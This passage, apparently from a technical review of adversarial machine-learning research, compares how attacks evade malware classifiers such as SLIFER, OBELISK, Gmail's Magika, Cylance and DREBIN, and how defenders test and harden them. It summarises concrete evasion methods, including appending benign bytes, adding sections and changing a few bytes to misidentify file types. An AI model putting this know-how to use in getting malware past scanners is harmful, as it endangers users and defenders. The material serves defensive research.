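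| Share of altered files detected | Sections, default thresholds | Sections, tuned thresholds | Appended bytes, default thresholds | Appended bytes, tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 86% | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| Without emulation | 76% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Without rules | 71% | 79% | 77% | 81% |

SLIFER had detected all the original programs because the EMBER model is one of its stages. Appending bytes lowered its detection rate by 13 percentage points with the default thresholds and 11 with the tuned ones. Tuning helped because it lowered the EMBER model's threshold, so the model caught some files that had only just evaded it. These percentages leave out the programs that never evaded the EMBER model. About 61 of the original 1,000 programs (6%) got past every stage with the default thresholds after the attackers appended bytes.

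The rules did better than expected because the added content sometimes matched them. Twenty files that had matched no rule before the alteration matched one afterwards, although nobody wrote these rules to detect evasion. One rule matches a piece of metadata that normally occurs once in a program, and the added sections had repeated it many times. Another matches signs of a packer that malware authors use, and some of the benign content came from a program packed with it.

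Appended bytes also had the opposite effect on two programs, which matched rules before the alteration but not after. These rules apply only to files below a certain size, which helps avoid false alarms, and the appended bytes apparently pushed both files over the limit. A defender could prevent this by measuring a file only up to the end of its last section, but that wouldn't help against added sections, which count towards this size too.

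Ponte and colleagues say that SLIFER's added robustness did not come from dynamic analysis. Attacks that add unused content should affect the emulation stage least, since they don't change what a program does. Nebula's detection rate fell only from 47% to 45% when the attackers added sections, but it was already low, partly because the emulator failed on so many files.

The claim is still too strong. Removing emulation lowered detection by 7 to 10 points, while removing the rules lowered it by 8 to 15. With appended bytes and tuned thresholds, emulation contributed slightly more than the rules. MalConv, which the attack did not target, must also have caught many of the files, but Ponte and colleagues did not test the system without it.

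They also found a smaller problem in the emulator's records, which a defender could fix. The emulator seems to name each program after its hash, which changes when any byte of the file changes. An alteration that does not affect a program's behaviour can therefore change the record of that behaviour, and so change Nebula's score. Replacing the name with a constant before scoring would remove this difference, but some noise would remain because some programs request the time or a thread number, which changes on every run.

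### Speed against robustness in OBELISK

The 2026 study by Ponte and colleagues examined a choice that SLIFER did not offer. The standard version of OBELISK sends a file to the emulator even if the static model considers it benign. In the faster versions, an attacker who fools the static model badly enough avoids the last stage.

The first of three faster versions trains both models on all the data. The second trains the static model only on files that the signatures and known hashes leave undecided. The third does the same, and trains the behaviour model only on files about which the static model is uncertain.

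The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Training took more than 100 hours for it and the first two fast versions, mostly to run programs in the emulator. The third fast version was the quickest to train. With the largest δ, it needed only 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611. It still detected about 96% of unaltered malware with roughly 1% false alarms, so anyone who tested only on ordinary files would probably choose it.

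Ponte and colleagues then altered 700 malicious programs by adding benign sections or appending up to 1.5 kilobytes. They considered four attackers. One knew nothing about the system and worked against a public substitute, one knew the signatures, one knew the static model, and one knew both. They counted a program as evasive if any of its altered versions went undetected.

The standard version was the most robust against almost all of these attackers, and the third fast version was the least robust. With the largest δ, the third version's behaviour model stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the first two stages. An intermediate δ of about 0.003 was a better compromise because its detection rate under attack was, on average, less than ten points below the standard version's.

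In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. As in SLIFER, the added content often matched a signature, and an attacker who has the signatures can choose other content. The 25% that were still stopped probably matched something in the original malware, which adding content can't remove. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, so they can't count on stopping 75%.

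Even unsuccessful attacks use up the defender's processing time. Added content slows feature extraction, and files that get past the first two stages take up time in the emulator. Ponte and colleagues suggest that someone could deliberately overload a system this way, but they haven't tested it.

An earlier paper from the same group seems to contradict the result on training data. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware Detection*, reported better robustness when they trained a model only on files that no rule had matched. However, they compared this model combined with the rules to a model used without rules, so the rules alone could explain the improvement. The 2026 study is the better test because every version of OBELISK has the same rules.

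The 2025 paper also shows why a vendor has to choose detection rules carefully. The rules used in the paper wrongly flagged 0.9% to 1% of benign files, and no threshold could lower that rate, because a rule either matches a file or doesn't. For the 2026 study, the group discarded every rule that raised a false alarm on the training data.

OBELISK's figures probably overstate robustness to real attackers. The attacks targeted individual stages rather than the whole system's verdict, because waiting for the emulator after every attempt would have taken too long. None tried to change a program's behaviour. The tests also left out files the system couldn't process, which were a fifth of the total for SLIFER.

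Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied attacks on behaviour reports. Their target was a type of model that a well-known commercial antivirus uses as a component. An automated attacker could add entries to a report, such as files opened, and replace most kinds of entry, but could not remove any. It evaded the model almost every time at first, but almost never after the model had been through several rounds of retraining on the altered reports.

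This result is encouraging for the dynamic stage, but it covers only three malware families and the kinds of change used in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also edited the reports instead of the programs. They estimated that altering and running real programs would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports.

### The file-type detector in Gmail

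An attacker can sometimes get past a malware scanner by keeping the file away from it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports work with Google on Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify the type of an attached file. Gmail uses the result to choose which specialised scanner examines the file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

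Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its start, middle and end. At the time, Gmail used the same fitted parameters as the public version, so an attacker could calculate which bytes to change. Nasr and colleagues changed only bytes that can be altered without breaking the file, such as those in comments. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases.

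Besides Magika, Gmail uses signatures, file extensions and other file-type checks, so malware that fools Magika may still be blocked. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the full attack with one malicious PDF, sent between their own accounts. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

The attack would succeed less often if Google kept its own model private. When Google's model differed from the attacker's only in the random choices made during training, changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% against a known model. But an attacker can train several substitute models and look for changes that fool all of them. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of an attack on a known model.

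Other defences had similar limits. Google could have Magika read bytes from secret positions in the file, but attackers with enough substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Training the model on altered files worked only when attackers changed no more bytes than were changed in the training files. Training on ten-byte changes also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

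### A secret key instead of a cleaning tool

The defence that worked best scrambles the input with a secret key. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. Google trains the model on the scrambled blocks, and an attacker without the key can't train a substitute on the same input.

One round of AES mixes the bytes much less than full AES, which would make two blocks that differ in a single bit look unrelated, so the model could learn very little. Accuracy fell significantly with more rounds. Identical blocks also stay identical after scrambling, so the model can still recognise common patterns, such as a standard header. One round adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses this defence.

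Nasr and colleagues tested it against an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with other keys. Changing 50 bytes misled the protected model only about 20% of the time, and some of those cases may have been ordinary mistakes by the model.

This protection differs from complete cleaning, which gives the classifier the same input with or without the attack. Scrambling with a key *k* is reversible, so two different inputs always stay different:

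*E*ₖ(*T*(*z*)) ≠ *E*ₖ(*z*) whenever the alteration changes a byte that the model reads.

With scrambling, the alteration still reaches the model, but the attacker can't calculate its effect. Scrambling fails once the key leaks, whereas complete cleaning works even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Scrambling also doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that chunk voting can.

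For a file-type detector, though, scrambling has the practical advantage of working without knowledge of the file's format. A cleaning tool can't identify unused bytes until the format is known, and the format is what Magika is meant to determine. Scrambling also deletes nothing, so it avoids the problem of installers that keep their contents in the overlay.

A key doesn't stop an attacker from submitting many versions of a file and seeing the results. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the protected model directly worked better than transferring attacks from substitutes. Enough random changes could also mislead the model. Many formats allow changes to more than 1,000 of their first 2,048 bytes, so a real attacker isn't limited to changing 50. Google can at least keep the key on its own servers. An antivirus company whose classifier runs on customers' computers would have to send the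 key to every customer, including attackers who buy the product.

### A vendor's account of its own fix

Companies rarely explain how they protect a classifier from altered files. One did in July 2019, after the security firm Skylight showed that it could mislead CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers took text from a video game whose files the product seemed to favour and added it to malware.

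Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* quotes Cylance's announcement of three changes. The company added checks to the parser that detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when some features carry too much weight relative to the others. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

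The last change fits Pierazzi and colleagues' claim that vendors drop brittle features first, and advocates of better features recommend the same change. The parser checks come closest to preprocessing, but it is unclear from the description whether the product deletes the added text, ignores it or treats it as suspicious.

The fix was quick. Skylight published its findings on 18 July, and the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists only versions from before 21 July as vulnerable. An attacker who found the weakness and kept it secret could have used it for much longer.

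Skylight called the attack a universal bypass, but BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says it got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. One of the researchers told TechTarget, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the effect on other products would depend on how heavily they relied on their AI model. He thought Symantec and Trend Micro didn't rely on theirs enough to be at risk.

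This is one product and one incident, so it is weak evidence of what other companies clean or unpack. The design that Ponte and colleagues reconstructed from vendors' documents has no stage that cuts overlays or resets headers, but vendors may have such a stage and not publish it.

### Testing for cleaning through VirusTotal

Researchers who can't inspect a detection product can look for signs that it removes alterations by submitting a malicious file to VirusTotal before and after altering it. If the product flags only the original, it probably didn't remove the alteration. Some products behaved this way in tests by Abusnaina and colleagues and by Scano and colleagues.

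If a product flags both the original file and the altered one, it may have removed the alteration or detected the altered file in some other way, so an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the product removes the alteration.

Because verdicts fluctuate, researchers should resubmit the unaltered file alongside the altered one, and submit altered benign files too. If a product flags a harmless program only after someone has appended ordinary text to it, the product is probably reacting to the alteration, and its detection of altered malware may have the same cause.

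## How far the constraints shrink the set of usable attacks

An altered file that evades one product may fail against another that removes overlays or counts sections, so whether a file counts as usable depends on the checks specified. For Windows malware, these might require that the program still does its harm, that the classifier labels it benign both before and after cleaning, and that an anomaly check doesn't flag it. Adding checks never increases the number of usable files. How much it reduces that number depends on how much the checks overlap and whether the attacker designed the files to pass them.

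### Adding a check to the list

Let *U*(*C*) be the set of altered files that pass every check in a list *C*, and let *c* be a new check. Any file that passes the longer list also passes the shorter one, so

*U*(*C* ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ *U*(*C*).

Pierazzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that an evasive file requires an evasive feature vector. Their constraints on real files include all the feature-level rules, so the constraints can't permit anything those rules forbid.

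This holds only if the old checks stay the same. A vendor that adds cleaning may score the cleaned file instead of the original, which can make a file that the classifier used to flag usable. This can happen with packed malware whose altered contents look benign. Raising the classifier's threshold to offset the new check's false alarms can have the same effect.

### Why success rates can't simply be multiplied

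Suppose a researcher alters 1,000 malicious files and 900 of them evade the classifier. Cleaning defeats 540 of these 900, and an anomaly check flags 450 of the same 900. If *b* files fail both tests, the number that pass both is 900 − 540 − 450 + *b* = *b* − 90.

| Relation between the two groups | Files that fail both tests | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning defeats every file that the anomaly check flags | 450 | 360 |
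| The two results are independent | 270 | 180 |
| The groups overlap as little as possible | 90 | 0 |

A paper might report only that 40% of the evasive files survive cleaning and 50% pass the anomaly check. Multiplying these gives 20%, or 180 of 900 files, but that is correct only if the results are independent, and they often won't be. A huge overlay may trigger the anomaly check and also disappear in cleaning, so the same files fail both tests and more than 20% pass both. But if some files have overlays and the rest have oddly named extra sections, cleaning may defeat the first kind while the anomaly check flags the second, leaving fewer than 20% that pass both. Researchers can avoid the problem by running both tests on every file and counting the files that pass both.

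### An Android attack designed around the constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malware. They trained DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, on two-thirds of the apps. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly across the features, so an attacker has to change more features. For each classifier, they took every malicious test app it detected (5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM) and added code from benign apps, using full knowledge of the classifier. In one setting they stopped as soon as the classifier scored the app as benign, and in the other they continued until the score was typical of benign apps.

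Every app that their software managed to build evaded the classifier. The table shows how many it built.

| Classifier | Score just benign | Score typical of benign apps |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues left the failed builds out of their 100% success rate because they attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool. That is reasonable for judging whether the attack is possible in principle, but an attacker with the same tool would succeed at most as often as the table shows. The rates in the table are lower where the attack needs more added code, probably because each addition is another chance for the tool to fail.

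The experiment shows that some attacks satisfy the constraints, but it can't show how many the constraints rule out, because the researchers didn't run the same attack without them. They also relied on the attack's design to make the apps plausible, so no app could fail the plausibility check. They tested robustness to preprocessing by confirming that one program optimiser didn't remove the opaque predicates, and tested behaviour by checking that the apps installed and started.

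### Earlier attacks, rebuilt and run

Scano and colleagues tried to reproduce this attack and others, and tested more thoroughly whether the altered apps still worked. They ran each original and altered app on a real phone for four minutes with automated taps. An altered app passed only if it didn't crash and made the same security-relevant calls to Android as the original.

| Attack | Passed basic build and installation tests | Ran without fatal errors | Behaved like the original |
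|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as published | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The first row is for DREBIN; the published code built no apps against Sec-SVM. ADE also built none from the new collection, so its row describes apps its authors had released. For the twice-repaired attack, the paper's text gives 38 working apps instead of 32. This discrepancy matters less than it seems, because a sample of 50 leaves an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way.

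Pierazzi and colleagues' original apps may have worked despite these results. Scano and colleagues traced the failed builds to a mismatch between the added code and the tool that inserts it, and found that the attack was sensitive to software versions. The earlier team had also seen its apps start on an emulator, perhaps with an older version of Android. After the repairs, roughly two-thirds of the apps worked, so the behaviour requirement reduced the set of usable attacks by about a third. The reduction was much larger for ADE.

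The alterations may not have caused every failure. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures also occurred when the researchers took the apps apart and rebuilt them without changes. In the other two, the monitoring software couldn't record all the calls. Comparing two runs of each unaltered app would show how many such failures to expect.

Scano and colleagues multiply the evasion rate by the share of apps that work to estimate how many do both. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN with 84% of apps in one collection, and they estimate that 48% both evade and work. If 56% work, as in the table, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. But the 50 apps in the later columns seem to come from the 66 that passed the basic tests, since 42 of them ran properly. In that case, only about 37% of all AdvDroidZero apps work, and the share that both work and evade can't be higher than that.

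### The size of the side effects

Scano and colleagues also counted the features that each attack changed. For Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, they counted them after the first repair, when all 100 apps evaded both classifiers.

| Average number of features changed | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as the attack estimated in advance | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 |
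| DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 |

About three-quarters of the changes for DREBIN, and half of those for Sec-SVM, were side effects missing from the attack's count. They came from supporting code that the transplanted pieces needed, or that the tool marked as needed. The finished apps were 24% larger on average and differed from the originals in 914 components, such as permissions, API calls and web addresses. DroidBreaker's apps were 0.17% larger and differed in fewer than nine components.

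DroidBreaker doesn't have to meet the plausibility and preprocessing constraints, so the gap between it and the older attack gives a rough idea of how much those constraints limit an attack. But DroidBreaker can also hide components that an app already has, whereas the older attack only adds code. Many of the older attack's side effects were also unnecessary, since the apps ran better after the second repair removed some of the supporting code. The same constraints would therefore limit an attacker less if they had a better tool.

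### What a smaller file costs the attacker

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, measured the price of one constraint more directly. Their attack, GAMMA, adds content from benign programs to the end of a Windows file or in new sections. It searches for the addition that minimises

malware score + λ × bytes added,

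where λ is a penalty for each byte. With a small λ, the attack makes large additions to secure an evasion. With a large λ, it keeps the file small and accepts that the classifier will catch more of its files.

The GAMMA experiment used 500 malicious programs and about 500 queries for each. In a separate test without an attack, the EMBER model detected 95% of malware and MalConv detected 69%. Each cell below gives the share of programs still detected and the average amount added to each program.

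| Penalty on size | EMBER model, appended | EMBER model, new sections | MalConv, appended | MalConv, new sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28%, 941 KB | 14%, 1,227 KB | 6%, 927 KB | 4%, 935 KB |
| Medium | 33%, 413 KB | 22%, 643 KB | 6%, 511 KB | 10%, 487 KB |
| Large | 52%, 302 KB | 57%, 356 KB | 63%, 298 KB | 39%, 359 KB |

Raising the penalty from small to medium roughly halves the added bytes and increases detection by at most eight points. Raising it from medium to large removes far fewer bytes and increases detection by 19 to 57 points. An attacker can therefore cut the first half-megabyte with little increase in detection, but evasion becomes much harder when the additions are down to around 300 kilobytes. Even if a vendor could measure the added bytes, a limit on them would stop few attacks unless it were strict.

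A penalty on file size is also a weaker constraint than a fixed limit. The averages include files that the classifier still caught, and they don't show how many evasive files stayed below any particular size. Demetrio and colleagues describe their attack as stealthier than earlier ones because it controls size, but their experiments don't include a separate anomaly check.

An attacker can partly make up for a size constraint with more queries. When the EMBER model returned only a yes-or-no verdict, raising the limit from 30 queries to 500 cut the average appended content from 945 to 661 kilobytes and lowered detection from 35% to 30%. Each query took about 0.6 seconds, so 500 queries would take about five minutes on a private copy of the classifier.

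### Half as many detections on VirusTotal

Scano and colleagues also submitted 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal. On average, 27% of about 70 scanners flagged the originals and 13% flagged DroidBreaker's versions. Any rebuilt Android app needs a new digital signature, so they also submitted copies with only the signature changed, and 22% of scanners flagged those. The new signature therefore accounts for five points of the 14-point drop, and DroidBreaker's other changes reduced detections by about 41% compared with the re-signed copies.

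Even that figure may be too high. DroidBreaker had ten queries per app and used the number of detections to guide its search, so its final version was the best of several. Verdicts on VirusTotal fluctuate, so the lowest of several counts will usually be below average even if the alterations have no effect. A fairer control would submit ten re-signed copies of each app and keep the lowest count.

Demetrio and colleagues avoided this bias by using only the EMBER model to choose their alterations. Across 200 Windows programs, the average number of detections fell from 46.6 to 34.5. Adding 50 kilobytes of random data instead lowered it to 40.8, almost half as large a drop.

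Even with the number of detections halved, about nine scanners still flagged the average DroidBreaker app. An app is usable only against the scanners that miss it, so the halved count doesn't mean that half the apps are usable. Two well-known mobile scanners missed most of the apps.

### No attack left, or a more expensive one

The share of altered files that survive also doesn't measure how many malicious programs still have a usable version. Suppose the 1,000 files in the earlier example are ten versions of each of 100 programs, and 180 files survive. They could all come from 18 programs, or they could include at least one version of every program. In the second case, the checks stop none of the 100 programs and only force the attacker to make more attempts.

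If each attempt has an independent 18% chance of success, an attacker needs 5.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 when the chance is 90%. Pierazzi and colleagues usually needed less than 100 seconds to alter an app. At that speed, the extra attempts would add only a few minutes. Failed attempts are riskier if the attacker can test only against the live product, because each one may give the vendor a sample.

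The expertise an attack requires is harder to measure. Scano and colleagues contacted the original authors, tried several settings and made two repairs before the published attack produced working apps. Many criminals would give up before that. But the expertise required can drop suddenly once somebody writes reliable software, because nobody else has to repeat the work.

Even in the first case, the experiment shows only that ten attempts failed for each of the other 82 programs. To show that no usable version exists, a defender needs a proof, such as a certificate that covers every change the attacker can make.

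*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) found that up to 82% of the altered examples from standard attacks broke rules that real network or phishing data must follow. Enforcing the rules raised the classifiers' accuracy by up to 34%. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that imposing such rules reduced a measure of classifiers' vulnerability by between 52% and almost 100% for most attacks.

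However, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports attacks that followed the rules from the start and succeeded every time for most of the inputs tried. Discarding invalid examples afterwards shows how often an attack happens to obey the rules, not whether valid examples exist. Sheatsley also found that the rules made valid examples much harder to produce, so they may require more effort from the attacker even where they don't prevent the attack. All three studies concern the features a classifier receives, so they don't show how many of the attacks would work in real traffic.

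### Testing against an attacker who knows about the cleaning

Researchers often test a cleaning tool on files from existing attacks, which overstates its protection against future ones. The existing attackers had no reason to avoid content that the tool removes, so it may neutralize nearly all their files and still do little against an attacker who expects it.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, call an attack oblivious if it ignores part of the defence and adaptive if it takes all of it into account. They retested eight Android malware classifiers, seven of them with defences. Fifteen earlier attacks had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time against the most robust classifier, PAD-SMA. A new attack designed for the kind of data these classifiers use succeeded against it 94.56% of the time, or 36.34%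 when it could change fewer than ten features.

PAD-SMA's earlier success was partly due to weak attacks. The features are all binary, and older attacks converted their results to binary values badly. A better conversion raised one existing attack's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8.25% to 36.82%. But Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only feature vectors. Given how many of the rebuilt Android apps didn't work, the success rate with real apps could be much lower than 94.56%.

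Image researchers have found a similar pattern with purification, which cleans an image before it is classified. *FlowPure* (2025) reports good protection against attackers who don't know about the cleaning, but a sharp fall in accuracy for every purification method it tested when the attacker had full knowledge. It also questions whether full knowledge should be the main benchmark, since few real attackers have it. That is a good reason to report results for both kinds of attacker.

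If cleaning the altered file produces the same file as cleaning the original, the defense works even against an informed attacker. The defender still has to test the whole system, because that attacker can choose an alteration that cleaning doesn't remove.

A report of such a test should include the following:

- What the attacker knows: that cleaning takes place, which tool does it, or its exact settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, for example, considers an attacker who knows how the detector selects bytes but not their exact positions.
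- The verdict the attacker was trying to change. It should be the final verdict of the whole system, after cleaning and every other check.
- The outcome for every malicious program at the start, including those that failed to build, stopped working or couldn't be parsed.
- The result of each check on each file, and the number of programs with at least one usable version.
- The same attacker's results without cleaning, and the false alarms on benign files with and without it.
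- Success at several limits on queries and computing time.

An informed attacker's true success rate can't be lower than an uninformed attacker's, because the informed attacker can always submit the same files. If an experiment finds a lower rate, the search for attacks was poor, and the low figure isn't evidence of a strong defence.

Query limits matter because an attack may still be improving when the experiment stops. Against DREBIN on a newer collection of apps, AdvDroidZero succeeded 10% of the time within 10 queries, 16% within 20, 27% within 30 and 31% within 40. A paper that reported only the last figure would describe an attacker who stops at 40 queries, but a real attacker might continue.
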